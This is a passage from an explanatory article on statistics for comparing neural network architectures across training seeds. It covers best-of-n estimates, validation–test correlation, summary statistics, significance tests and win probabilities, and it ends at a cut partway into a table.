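Bajgar and colleagues propose to keep the idea of a best run but fix the number of runs it refers to. Suppose someone trains *n* independent runs of an architecture, and let *F*(*x*) be the probability that a single run has a validation score of at most *x*. The best of the *n* runs scores at most *x* only if all of them do. Since the runs are independent, their probabilities multiply:

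$$P(\max \le x) = F(x)^n$$

In practice *F* is unknown, but *m* finished runs provide an estimate of it. Sort them from the lowest to the highest validation score and treat each as equally likely to come up in a new draw. One draw then falls among the lowest *j* runs with probability *j*/*m*, and *n* draws all fall there with probability (*j*/*m*)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that they all fall among the lowest *j* − 1 leaves the probability that run *j* is the best of the *n* draws:

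$$w_j = \left(\frac{j}{m}\right)^n - \left(\frac{j-1}{m}\right)^n$$

These probabilities serve as weights. Because one chooses by validation score but cares about the test score, the estimate applies them to the test scores:

$$\text{best-of-}n = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\, t_j$$

Here $t_j$ is the test score of the run with the *j*-th lowest validation score. Runs that tie on validation share their combined weight equally.

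The invented table has no validation scores, so in the following calculation the same numbers serve both to choose a run and to score it. With five runs and *n* = 3, the weights are 1/125, 7/125, 19/125, 37/125 and 61/125. For A this gives

$$\frac{1\cdot 78 + 7\cdot 80 + 19\cdot 81 + 37\cdot 84 + 61\cdot 92}{125} = 87.18$$

Repeating the calculation for each *n* on dataset 1 gives these scores:

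| Runs to choose from (*n*) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.00 | **86.00** | 84.00 |
| 2 | 85.56 | **86.80** | 84.80 |
| 3 | 87.18 | **87.20** | 85.20 |
| 4 | **88.31** | 87.43 | 85.43 |
| 5 | **89.13** | 87.58 | 85.58 |

With *n* = 1, the best-of-*n* score is the average, and B leads by three points. A catches up as *n* grows and leads from *n* = 4. A gains more from selection because its scores vary more. Most of its gain comes from the run that scored 92, which carries 59% of the weight at *n* = 4.

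The crossing point also depends on the estimator. The formula samples runs with replacement, so it can draw the same run twice and miss the top one. This makes the estimate too low when *m* is not much larger than *n*. For normally distributed scores with *m* = *n* = 5, the estimate averages 0.90 standard deviations above the mean, but the correct value is 1.16. Averaging the best scores from all groups of three different runs removes the bias at *n* = 3, where A then already leads by 88.5 to 87.5. But at *n* = 5 the unbiased method returns A's top score of 92, so it depends entirely on one run.

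An estimator of the best-of-*n* score should have small bias and variance. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) measured both by simulation, drawing 10,000 samples of 30 scores from a known distribution so that estimates could be compared with the correct answer. The practical remedy for high variance is to train considerably more than *n* runs. Bajgar and colleagues found that the best-of-five score then varied much less than the score of the single best run.

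### How the correlation between validation and test scores matters

If validation and test scores follow a joint normal distribution, the best-of-*n* score has a simple form. Let *μ* and *σ* be the mean and standard deviation of the test scores, and *ρ* the correlation between validation and test scores across runs. A run whose validation score is *z* standard deviations above average has an expected test score of *μ* + *ρσz*. The best of *n* validation scores lies on average *c*(*n*) standard deviations above the mean, where *c*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. Hence

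$$\text{best-of-}n = \mu + \rho\,\sigma\,c(n)$$

The constant *c*(5) is 1.163 and *c*(10) is 1.539, so going from five runs to ten increases the expected gain by only about a third. If *ρ* is zero, choosing the run with the best validation score is no better than choosing a run at random.

On dataset 1, A has a mean of 83 and a standard deviation of 5.48, and B has a mean of 86 and a standard deviation of 1.58. If both architectures have the same correlation *ρ*, their scores at *n* = 5 are 83 + 6.37*ρ* and 86 + 1.84*ρ*, so A leads only if *ρ* exceeds about 0.66. If their correlations differ, the minimum A needs to lead is between 0.47 and 0.76, depending on B's correlation.

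With hyperparameters fixed, Bajgar and colleagues measured correlations of 0.10 for a ResNet on CIFAR-100 and 0.18 for the AS Reader, both far below this threshold. These are rank correlations, but for normally distributed scores they hardly differ from the *ρ* in the formula. At 0.18, B would lead A by 86.3 to 84.1, and A would need more than ten thousand runs to match B. The reversal in the table above therefore depends on using the same scores to choose the runs and to evaluate them, which amounts to setting *ρ* to 1.

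When Bajgar and colleagues also varied the AS Reader's hyperparameters at random, the correlation rose to 0.83. Bad settings lower both validation and test scores, so they show up on the validation set. At that correlation, A would lead B by 88.3 to 87.5. Selection is therefore much more useful for discarding bad settings than for finding good seeds. The formula assumes independent runs, so it does not cover search methods that use earlier results to decide what to try next.

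The choice of *n* should reflect how many models a user would actually train. Bajgar and colleagues used five for the AS Reader because each model takes about two hours to train, so someone could train all five overnight. If *n* were left open, a researcher who favours A could report *n* = 4 and one who favours B could report *n* = 3. *Show Your Work* (2019) avoids the choice by plotting the expected best validation score for every *n*, so readers can look up the value for the number of models they can train. The method was designed for hyperparameter searches, but the calculation is the same for seeds. For test scores, a paper could report *μ*, *σ* and *ρ* and let readers calculate the expected score for their own *n*.

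### Whether lucky runs stay lucky

The correlation *ρ* is low when the runs differ mainly in which examples they happen to get right, and high when some runs really are better than others. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, separated these two kinds of variation by training a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. After the longest training, 64 passes through the data, the networks averaged 94.42 percent accuracy on the 10,000 test images, and the luckiest exceeded 95 percent.

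Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. The best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

The explanation is that a network's errors on different images are almost independent of one another. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one particular image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these events are independent, 21.97% of the runs should get both right, and 21.83% did. Each run's accuracy then behaves like the average of many coin flips, one per test image. If a fraction $\varepsilon_i$ of the runs get image *i* wrong and there are *N* images, the variance between runs should be

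$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the 0.149 that Jordan observed. The small excess gives an estimate of how much the networks really differ. Their accuracies would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar images.

Real differences thus account for about a twentieth of the variance in the test scores. With validation and test sets of 10,000 images each, this implies that a run's validation and test scores have a correlation of about 0.05. By the formula for normal scores, the best of 100 such runs on the validation set would score 0.37 points above average there, but only about 0.02 points above average on new images.

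This result undermines Picard's conclusion that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Picard inferred this from the 10,000 seeds and a smaller set of longer runs, because the spread between seeds stopped shrinking once training had converged. But a stable spread also appears when all the networks are almost equally good, and Picard did not check the top seeds on a fresh set of images.

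For two-class tasks, Jordan derived a rule for how much test error varies between runs by chance. If the share of networks that choose a class matches how often that class is correct, and the networks hardly differ in real quality, the variance between runs is approximately the error rate divided by 2*N*, where *N* is the number of test examples. A classifier that errs on 10 percent of 1,000 test examples should have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points between runs, even if all its runs are equally good. The rule closely predicted the variation in 511 two-class tasks that Jordan made by regrouping the classes of CIFAR-10.

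Some kinds of training do produce runs of different quality. After only four passes through the data, the standard deviation of the test scores was 0.56 points, and Jordan estimated the real standard deviation at 0.52, so a network that did well on one half of the images also tended to do well on the other. Fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network further on a new task, has a similar effect when it is unstable. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The real standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. Training the larger model several times and keeping the best run is therefore worthwhile, but the smaller model's top 15% of runs on validation data were only 0.09 points above average on the test set.

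Runs can also differ more on data unlike their training data. Among 1,000 networks that Jordan trained on ImageNet photographs, the real standard deviation was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. Someone who needs to classify sketches therefore has more to gain from choosing between runs, but should use a validation set of sketches, since the best network on photographs may not be the best on sketches.

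Whether a lucky run also scores well on a second test set can depend on the dataset, even for the same kind of score. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* compared each network's certified robustness on two test sets. The correlation between the two scores was never below 96.6 percent for networks that recognise handwritten digits, but it fell as low as 31.1 percent for networks trained on a dataset called Mars Frost. It therefore makes sense to split the held-out data in half and check whether the runs rank in the same order on both halves before using compute to search for good seeds.

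### The probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind developed probes that read the activations of a deployed language model and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers had to choose single trained models, so they trained each probe architecture with 100 seeds, kept the seed with the lowest validation loss and reported its test loss. The loss combines missed attacks with false alarms and gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests.

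The chosen seed had a lower test loss than the median seed, by 0.003 for the median architecture and by 0.008 on average. The average is higher because a few erratic architectures improved a lot. In one of them, selection lowered the loss from 0.076 to 0.045, though in another it raised the loss from 0.084 to 0.086.

Many architectures had much better seeds than the ones chosen. The erratic architecture that reached 0.045 had a seed with a test loss of 0.022, but choosing by validation data missed it. The researchers had deliberately made the test data different in kind from the validation data, as deployment data would be. They suggest that a better mix of validation data might bring the chosen seed closer to the best one.

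The choice of architecture mattered far more than the choice of seed. In the study's text, the lowest median-seed loss is 0.025, and the mean linear probe, which averages its scores over the whole prompt, has a median of 0.064. The study's detailed table lists the lowest median as 0.027, but even with that figure, the gap between the two medians is twelve times the typical gain from choosing a seed.

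Among the best architectures, however, the order depends on whether they are ranked by their median loss or by their best seed. The architecture with the lowest median loss, 0.027, improved only to 0.026 with its best validation seed. Two others had medians of 0.031 and 0.029, and both reached 0.025. The order reverses as it did between A and B, but the differences here are so small that they could easily be due to chance.

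To find out which differences were reliable, the researchers estimated how often one architecture would beat another if they trained 100 new seeds of each and again kept the best on validation data. They used a bootstrap, which imitates new experiments by resampling existing results. Each repetition draws 100 seeds with replacement from an architecture's 100 and picks the one with the lowest validation loss. The spread of the picked seeds' test losses shows how much the procedure's outcome varies.

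The researchers' preferred architecture beat both linear probes in every resample, and it won more than 99% of the comparisons with an ordinary attention probe and with MultiMax, another design the study introduced. It was about evenly matched with the leading rivals. It won 51% of the comparisons with an architecture that AlphaEvolve found (a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score), and 48% against a variant of itself that combines its internal scores differently. The variant had a slightly lower test loss, but the researchers did not focus on it because its results were much more uncertain.

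These percentages depend almost entirely on three of the 100 trained probes for each architecture. By the weights derived above, with *m* = *n* = 100, the seed with the best validation score is selected in 63% of the draws, the next best in 23% and the third in 9%. The researchers recognised this problem when they drew error bars, and smoothed the distribution of losses before resampling from it. Three probes are enough to establish the advantage over the mean linear probe, whose best seed on the test data still had a loss of 0.061. They would not be enough to separate the top designs even if the percentages differed more.

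The bootstrap also leaves out the uncertainty from the limited number of test examples, because every resample uses the same test set. The study calls all of its top designs' advantages over the linear, attention and MultiMax probes statistically significant, although the variant beat the attention probe in only a little over 91% of resamples.

In a further experiment on public text classification tasks, the top architectures beat a logistic regression from earlier work by about 0.03 in AUC. That is about three times the average gain from taking each architecture's best seed in hindsight, which was 0.011. The best architecture's lead over the experiment's own linear probe was 0.109, again about ten times the gain from the best seed. But that probe was poorly trained, with a median AUC of 0.814 against 0.944 for the logistic regression, which is also a linear method. The researchers suspect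 that their training settings suited only the larger probes.

### Using a typical run

Sometimes a researcher needs a single trained model but doesn't need the best one, for instance to examine how the network works. A run near the median is then a better choice, because a lucky run might also be unusual in other ways.

In *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding*, Kwon, Somaiya and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise which digit a person was silently saying from recordings of the brain's magnetic fields. They tried seven network sizes with ten seeds each and chose the size with the highest average validation accuracy, 26.8 percent. Its average test accuracy was 22.6 percent, where guessing would give 10 percent. To find out which moments in the recordings the network relied on, they analysed the run whose validation accuracy was closest to the median.

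Four runs were equally close, so Kwon and colleagues broke the tie by picking the one whose test accuracy was nearest to the median. Using the test set to choose a model is normally a mistake, but here it favoured a run with middling test accuracy over the one with the highest. The tie-break also did not affect the choice of network size or the reported average.

*LODESTAR* (2026), a method for selecting answers from a language model that consults documents, applied the same principle to only three runs, which scored 0.5283, 0.5343 and 0.5390. All the paired statistical tests used the middle run. This rules out the suspicion that they used a lucky run, but the median of three runs can still be some way from the true median.

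A run with a typical score may not behave typically, because two runs can reach the same accuracy with quite different weights and rely on different features of the data. Researchers who explain how one median run works should therefore check that the explanation holds for a few other runs before attributing it to the architecture.

### Averaging the weights of several runs

Another option is to combine the runs into one model. If four runs of one architecture end with weights $\theta_1$ to $\theta_4$, one can average each weight separately:

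$$\bar\theta = \tfrac{1}{4}(\theta_1 + \theta_2 + \theta_3 + \theta_4)$$

The result, called a model soup, is a single network that takes no more compute to run than any of the four. It also removes the need for validation data to choose between them.

In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same pre-trained language model four times to sort search results by relevance, then averaged the final weights. The score they report is highest when the most relevant documents come first. On one group of benchmarks, the combined model scored 0.641, while the four runs averaged 0.640. On another group, it scored 0.547, while the four runs averaged 0.544, and it beat all four.

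The standard deviation between runs was about 0.001 on both groups, so the first gain can't be distinguished from noise and the second is only suggestive. There was also only one combined model to test. Three of the four runs shared the same seed and differed only in hardware and technical settings, so we can learn little from the experiment about averaging over seeds.

Averaging the weights of several runs requires those weights to lie in the same low-error region, which is more likely when the runs start from the same pre-trained network. Kwok and colleagues found that when two runs diverge early in training, the error rises along the straight line between their solutions. The average of the two networks lies on that line, so it can be much worse than either.

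A combined model also takes several times as much training as a single run, which matters when the two are compared. When Lin and colleagues tested other pre-trained networks and other training data, they compared each new run with one of their four original runs rather than with the combined model. In their main results, however, they compared the combined model with single models from other groups. On the first group of benchmarks it led the best fine-tuned rival by 0.020, so the averaging made no real difference. On the second group it led by 0.006, while an average single run would have led by only 0.003.

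## Averaging over seeds and testing whether the gap is real

To recommend an architecture for retraining, a researcher summarizes each architecture's runs as one number and then tests whether the difference between two such numbers could be due to chance. On dataset 1 of the invented table, B has a higher mean than A (86.0 versus 83.0), but five runs of each are too few to establish that B is better.

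### Which summary of the runs to compare

The mean is the score to expect from one new run. It weights every run equally, so one diverged run, in which training breaks down and leaves the network close to guessing, can lower it a lot. The median is the middle score, and the interquartile mean is the average of the runs left after dropping the lowest and highest quarters. The worst run and the share of failed runs show how reliable an architecture is.

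Suppose B's 84 percent run had instead diverged and ended at 10 percent. The last column of the table shows how each summary would change.

| Summary, dataset 1 | A | C | B | B with one diverged run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 83.0 | 84.0 | 86.0 | 71.2 |
| Median | 81 | 84 | 86 | 86 |
| Interquartile mean | 81.7 | 84.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| Worst run | 78 | 82 | 84 | 10 |
| Share of failed runs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

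The diverged run moves B from first to last by the mean, but B stays first by the median and the interquartile mean. The better summary depends on what happens to failed runs in practice. A researcher who restarts them will get an average of 86.5 and need 1.25 training runs per usable model. Dietterich's mail filter trains unattended on each user's machine, where nobody would restart it, so its maker should use the mean.

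Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the interquartile mean for reinforcement learning. It is less affected by outliers than the mean and, with few runs, more precise than the median. They proposed it for scores pooled over many tasks, but researchers also apply it to the seeds of a single task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to nine seeds because some of its score distributions have long tails or two peaks. The calculation then ignores the two worst runs.

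Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, object that the runs an interquartile mean leaves out may be the ones a reader most needs to know about. They studied DQN, a standard algorithm that trains a network to estimate the value of each possible action, and found rare catastrophic failures in nearly every environment they tested. Some agents trained to land a spacecraft flew away instead, and some agents in a cliff world learned to jump over the edge immediately. If such failures affect fewer than a quarter of the runs, the interquartile mean can leave them out completely. Reports that give an interquartile mean over seeds should therefore always give the share of failed runs too.

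The mean can also mislead when scores fall into two groups. Patterson and colleagues found a mean score of about −425 over 1,000 DQN runs on the Mountain Car task. Most runs scored near −450 and a minority near −250, so the mean described neither group. Plotting the individual scores shows this, and the plot takes little space when there are only five or ten runs.

The worst run tends to get worse as the number of runs grows, so architectures can be compared on their worst run only if they have the same number of runs. Measuring the share of runs that fail requires defining failure in advance and doing far more runs than most papers include. If an architecture fails 45% of the time, one in 20 five-run experiments will still have no failures. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 runs without a failure. On the PuddleWorld task, about one DQN run in 20 failed. At that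 rate, there is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten runs will include no failures, which would make the algorithm look both better and steadier than it is.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the ranking of several well-known algorithms on Atari games depended on whether they summarized scores with the median or the interquartile mean. Researchers should therefore choose the summary statistic before they see the scores.

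### Spread between runs and uncertainty about the average

Dividing the standard deviation *s* of the runs by the square root of their number *n* gives the standard error of the mean:

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The standard error measures how far the average of these *n* runs is likely to be from the average of an unlimited number of runs. On dataset 1, A's standard deviation of 5.48 gives a standard error of 2.45, and B's 1.58 gives 0.71. With more runs, the standard deviation approaches its true value and the standard error shrinks towards zero. Someone who plans to train A once needs the standard deviation, but comparing A's average with B's requires the standard error.

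Papers often print a number after a plus-or-minus sign without saying whether it is the standard deviation or the standard error. A's result could correctly be written as "83.0 ± 5.5" using the standard deviation or "83.0 ± 2.4" using the standard error. Neither range is a 95% confidence interval. For five runs with normally distributed scores, that interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side of the average, which gives 76.2 to 89.8 for A and 84.0 to 88.0 for B. An interval of one standard error on each side would contain the true average only 63% of the time.

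The intervals for A and B overlap, but their averages could still differ reliably, because the standard error of a difference is smaller than the sum of the two standard errors. Comparing them requires an interval or a test for the difference itself.

### Testing B's lead over A

Welch's t-test compares two averages without assuming that the runs of both architectures vary equally. *EURO-5K* (2026), a benchmark for finding reporting obligations in European Union law, used it for models trained with five seeds each because one had a standard deviation of 4.3 points and another only 1.2. A and B differ by a similar factor. The test divides the gap by its standard error:

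$$t = \frac{\bar{s}_B - \bar{s}_A}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}} = \frac{86.0 - 83.0}{\sqrt{30/5 + 2.5/5}} = \frac{3.0}{2.55} = 1.18$$

Because the standard error is itself an estimate, the test compares *t* with a distribution that has heavier tails than the normal one. The degrees of freedom determine how heavy they are:

$$\nu = \frac{(s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B)^2}{\dfrac{(s_A^2/n_A)^2}{n_A - 1} + \dfrac{(s_B^2/n_B)^2}{n_B - 1}} = \frac{6.5^2}{6^2/4 + 0.5^2/4} \approx 4.7$$

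The *p*-value is about 0.3. If A and B had the same true average, about three experiments in ten would produce a gap at least this large relative to its standard error. The 95% interval for B's lead runs from −3.7 to 9.7 points.

A permutation test checks this result without assuming that the scores are normally distributed. If the architectures made no difference, any five of the ten scores would be equally likely to be B's. There are 252 ways to choose five, and 78 of them (31%) give a gap of three points or more in either direction.

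The evidence that B beats C is stronger, although the gap is only two points. Both architectures vary little from run to run, so the standard error is 1.0, which gives a *t* of 2.0 and a *p*-value of 0.08. B's lead over A is harder to establish because one run of A scored 92. Without that run, B would lead by 5.25 points with a standard error of 1.44, and the *p*-value would be about 0.02. But 92 is a real outcome of training A, and dropping it because it is unusual would discard the best evidence of how much A varies.

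A *p*-value of 0.3 is also no evidence that A and B are equally good. The interval is compatible with B being nine points better or three points worse. Agarwal and colleagues advise researchers to report such intervals and avoid significance tests, since readers often take "not significant" to mean "no difference". Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, consider a test the mandatory first step. For Welch's test the two recommendations are consistent, because the 95% interval excludes zero exactly when the *p*-value is below 0.05. The interval is better to report because it contains more information.

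### How the tests behave with few runs

Colas and colleagues simulated thousands of experiments to measure how often each test detects a real difference and how often it reports one that doesn't exist. The next table shows the share of real differences that four tests detected with five runs per algorithm. The scores were normally distributed with equal standard deviations, and the table gives the true gap in units of that standard deviation.

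| True gap | Welch | Mann–Whitney | Permutation | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 7% | 11% | 21% |
| 1 | 27% | 21% | 30% | 46% |
| 2 | 77% | 68% | 79% | 91% |

B's lead over A is about 0.74 of their pooled standard deviation. If that were the true gap, Welch's test with five runs would detect it in well under 27% of experiments, so the inconclusive result on dataset 1 was likely.

The bootstrap test declares differences too readily, which is the only reason it seems to perform best. It resamples each architecture's runs with replacement, recomputes the gap many times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as an interval. Five scores poorly represent all the scores an architecture could produce. Resampling them understates the standard error by a factor of $\sqrt{4/5}$, and the method does not account for uncertainty in the standard deviation. Its interval for B's lead over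 A is about nine points wide, compared with 13 for Welch's method. Colas and colleagues recommend never using the bootstrap test with fewer than 50 runs per algorithm.

Other papers disagree about how many runs are needed. Patterson and colleagues recommend bootstrap intervals by default and found about 20 runs sufficient on PuddleWorld. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, recommends at least 100 seeds for each combination of algorithm and environment. Agarwal and colleagues found that ten runs give good intervals, but they pooled scores over 26 games and so resampled 260 scores rather than ten. For a single dataset with five or ten seeds, Welch's interval is safer than a bootstrap interval.

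Welch's test has weaknesses too. When at least one algorithm's scores were skewed, the test's false-alarm rate in the simulations rose from the intended 5% to about 10%, and adding more runs did not fix this. Colas and colleagues suggest a significance threshold of 0.01 when the shape of the distribution is uncertain. No test can correct for a rare failure that did not occur in any of the runs.

When seeds are paired, the test should use the differences within pairs. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes bootstrapping these differences, with a correction for bias and skew. The correction is reliable only with many pairs. The sign-flip test is exact with any number of pairs, provided the differences would be symmetric around zero if neither architecture were better. Its *p*-value is how often randomly flipping the signs of the differences would give an average at least as extreme as the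 observed one. But *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* (2026) points out that five pairs allow only 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs. The smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is therefore 2/32, or 0.0625, so even a win on all five seeds cannot reach the 5% level. With six pairs, the smallest possible value is 0.031.

Rankings usually involve several comparisons, and each one can produce a false alarm. Ten architectures make 45 pairs, so a threshold of 0.05 would produce about two false alarms on average if all ten were equally good. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0011 here. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also mentions controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the differences declared real. This is less strict and suits studies with many related comparisons.

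*Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026) shows how much the outcome can depend on the score used. It compares four architectures for small language models with ten seeds each. Every pair of architectures differed in loss on held-out text, with *p*-values below 10⁻¹⁰. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, the architectures scored within one point of one another, and the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.6. Only one of the three alternatives differed significantly from the baseline after a Bonferroni correction (*p* = 0.005). That difference was reversed on a supplement to BLiMP, and the paper rightly draws no conclusion about which architecture is better at grammar.

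### Win probability as a measure of the gap

With enough runs, even a difference too small to matter becomes statistically significant. The win probability measures how large the gap is compared with the spread between runs. On dataset 1, pairing each run of B with each run of A gives 25 pairs. B wins 19 of these and ties one, which counts as half a win, so its win probability is 19.5/25, or 78%.

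This win probability comes from the same ten runs as the *p*-value of 0.3 and is just as uncertain, although it sounds more decisive. It also ignores the size of each win. If A's top run had scored 99 instead of 92, A's average would rise to 84.4, but B would still win 78% of the pairs.

Bouthillier and colleagues turn the win probability into a decision rule with two conditions:

1. The lower end of its 95% interval must lie above 0.5, so that chance is an unlikely explanation.
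2. The upper end must lie above 0.75, so that the data are compatible with a gap large enough to matter.

To compute the interval, they pair the runs, at random if the seeds are not paired, and resample the pairs with replacement. The 0.75 threshold is a convention, which they chose because it separated published improvements from noise on their five tasks. The estimate can be below 0.75 as long as the interval extends above it. If B won 20 of 29 pairs, the estimate would be 0.69 with an interval of 0.52 to 0.86, and B would pass. If B won 180 of 300 pairs, the interval would be about 0.54 to 0.66, so B would be reliably better, but by too little to count.

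On dataset 1, B typically wins four of five random pairs. Resampling five pairs with four wins gives an interval of 0.4 to 1.0, so B fails the first condition. The rule is also unreliable if B wins all five pairs, because every resample then consists of wins and the interval shrinks to the single value 1.0. Even if two architectures were equally good, one of them would win all five pairs in one experiment out of 16. This is a good reason to follow the recommendation of 29 runs per architecture.

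Bouthillier and colleagues simulated normally distributed scores, with variances measured on their tasks, to estimate how often this rule and two common alternatives go wrong. The alternatives declare a winner when the gap exceeds a fixed threshold of about two standard deviations of a single run, which matched the average improvement between published results. A false positive means declaring an algorithm better when its true win probability is at most 0.5, and a false negative means missing one whose true win probability is above 0.75.

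| Rule | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Single run each, fixed threshold | about 10% | about 75% |
| Average of 50 runs each, fixed threshold | under 5% | about 90% |
| Win probability from 50 pairs | about 5% | about 30% |

It may seem strange that averaging 50 runs misses more real improvements than looking at one. The threshold is the cause. For normal scores with standard deviation *σ*, a true gap of *δ* gives a win probability of

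$$P(\text{win}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A win probability of 0.75 thus corresponds to a gap of 0.95*σ*, less than half the threshold of 2*σ*. The difference between two single runs is so noisy that it exceeds the threshold 23% of the time anyway. The difference between two averages of 50 runs has a standard error of only 0.2*σ*, so it stays close to 0.95*σ* and practically never does. An architecture would need a win probability of about 0.92 before this rule detected it half the time.

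The simulation is therefore an argument against fixed thresholds. Bouthillier and colleagues explain that a t-test removes the problem by adjusting the threshold to the variance and the number of runs. With 50 runs each, the test would require a gap of only about 0.4*σ*. Researchers who use Welch's test on averages don't need to switch to win probabilities to control error rates, though the win probability is still a useful measure of the gap's size.

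The win probability is closely related to the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the runs together. Colas and colleagues simulated two algorithms with the same median and found that the test raised many false alarms when one algorithm's scores were skewed and the other's were symmetric. More runs made this worse. Two algorithms with equal medians can still have a win probability other than one half, so some of these alarms correctly detected a difference in win probability. The test is a poor way to compare medians or means when the distributions have different shapes.

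### Requiring every run to win

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ArchitectureIQ*, use a much stricter rule. Their benchmark tests whether language models and human researchers can predict which of three ways of training a network will work best on a synthetic dataset. Each question needs an answer that nobody can dispute, so they trained every candidate with ten seeds and kept a question only if the winner's worst run beat the best run of every rival. In terms of the final test loss *L* of candidate *i* with seed *k*, the winner *w* must satisfy

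$$\max_{k} L_{w,k} < \min_{i \neq w}\, \min_{k} L_{i,k}$$

Chance differences between seeds would almost never make all ten runs of one architecture beat all ten runs of the other. If the two architectures were equally good, the probability of this would be 2 divided by the 184,756 ways of choosing ten runs out of 20, or about one in 92,000.

But the rule misses most real differences. Among ten normally distributed runs, the best is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the worst 1.54 below. Two architectures with the same spread must therefore differ by about 3.1 standard deviations to have an even chance of complete separation, which corresponds to a win probability of 98.5%. More runs produce more extreme scores, so the required gap grows, to about five standard deviations with 100 runs each. Ordinary tests become more sensitive with more runs, so this rule should not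 generally replace them.

No architecture in the invented table wins any dataset by this rule. C comes closest on dataset 2, where its worst run and A's best run both scored 68. Welch's test gives a *p*-value of about 0.01 for the same comparison, which would usually be enough to prefer C.

Strictness makes sense for a benchmark because a wrong answer key does more harm than a discarded question. Ren and colleagues also note that the winner was shown to be stable only over the ten seeds they ran, with the data and split fixed. They add that the 500 questions were selected as clear-cut cases, so the benchmark does not show how often one architecture clearly beats another in ordinary research.

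### The objection to varying only the seed

All of these methods take the runs as given, and in most papers the runs of an architecture differ only in their seed. Bethard considers this a risky way to compare architectures. He argues that the seed is a hyperparameter like the learning rate, and that a comparison has one of two aims.

The first aim is to compare the best model that each architecture can produce, as a leaderboard does. Most models trained with different random seeds are then worse than they could be, so averaging them underestimates both architectures. Researchers should instead tune the seed along with everything else, keep the best model and resample the test examples to see how certain its lead is. The second aim is to compare the whole family of models that each architecture can produce. Runs that differ only in their seed are "a small biased slice" of that family, so researchers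 should vary all the hyperparameters together and compare the resulting distributions. Bethard allows one exception, for systems in which the seed is the only thing a user can change.

Bethard also examined how language processing researchers use seeds by searching the field's main archive in June 2021 for papers mentioning both "random seed" and "neural network". Of the 85 relevant papers, 24 used one fixed seed and another 24 compared architectures by varying only the seed. The other 37 used seeds in ways Bethard considers safe: to select a model, to combine several models, or to measure how sensitive a model is to its seed. One person sorted the papers, and the search covered only the first 100 results, so the counts are a rough illustration. Bethard suspects that single seeds are more common than this, because papers that never mention a seed probably used just one.

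Many researchers reject the idea that the seed is a hyperparameter. Colas and colleagues state in a footnote that it "is not an hyperparameter". Patterson and colleagues distinguish a *fully specified* algorithm, with all its hyperparameters set, from an *unspecified* one, with some left open. A seed average describes the fully specified algorithm, which is what a reader who follows the same recipe will train.

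A seed also differs from a learning rate in practice, because a learning rate that works well usually still works after small changes to the data or the code. A seed just sets a sequence of random numbers, and that sequence has a different effect once the network has another layer or the data come in another order. Where the best runs do not stay ahead on new test data, as with Jordan's image classifiers, tuning the seed mostly selects for luck. *FewNLU* (2021), a benchmark for learning language tasks from few examples, sensibly treats searching over seeds as a way to get the best performance but holds that a fair comparison of methods should use the average.

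Bethard's objection still holds when a paper claims more than its runs support. Five seeds with one learning rate can show that B beats A under that training recipe, but many papers conclude from such runs that B is the better architecture. Omi and colleagues found that hyperparameters often affect scores more than seeds do, so the choice of recipe can easily determine which architecture scores higher.

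The objection also applies when researchers report results on the seeds they used for tuning. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) tuned algorithms on a few seeds and then tested the chosen settings on five new ones. On one control task, the best settings did more than four times worse on the new seeds. Comparing a new method on its tuning seeds with older methods on fresh seeds would give the new method an unfair advantage, even with a careful statistical test.

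If researchers vary all the hyperparameters, as Bethard suggests, the result depends on the range they sample from. A wide range penalises an architecture that is sensitive to its learning rate but excellent once tuned, even though nobody would use it untuned. To compare architectures as people actually use them, it is better to repeat the whole hyperparameter search for every run. If that takes too much compute, researchers can repeat the seed comparison under two or three reasonable training recipes and report whether the same architecture wins each time.

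## Checking whether the winner changes with the seed

A researcher who already has several runs per architecture can rank the architectures separately within each seed, with no extra training. This shows how often someone who trained each architecture only once would have picked a different winner from the one with the best average. The average itself gives only one winner, and a significance test shows only whether that winner's lead could be due to chance.

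### Ranking within each seed

The invented table lists each architecture's runs from lowest to highest and leaves out the seeds. Suppose the fifteen runs on dataset 1 came from five seeds as follows.

| Seed | A | B | C | Order |
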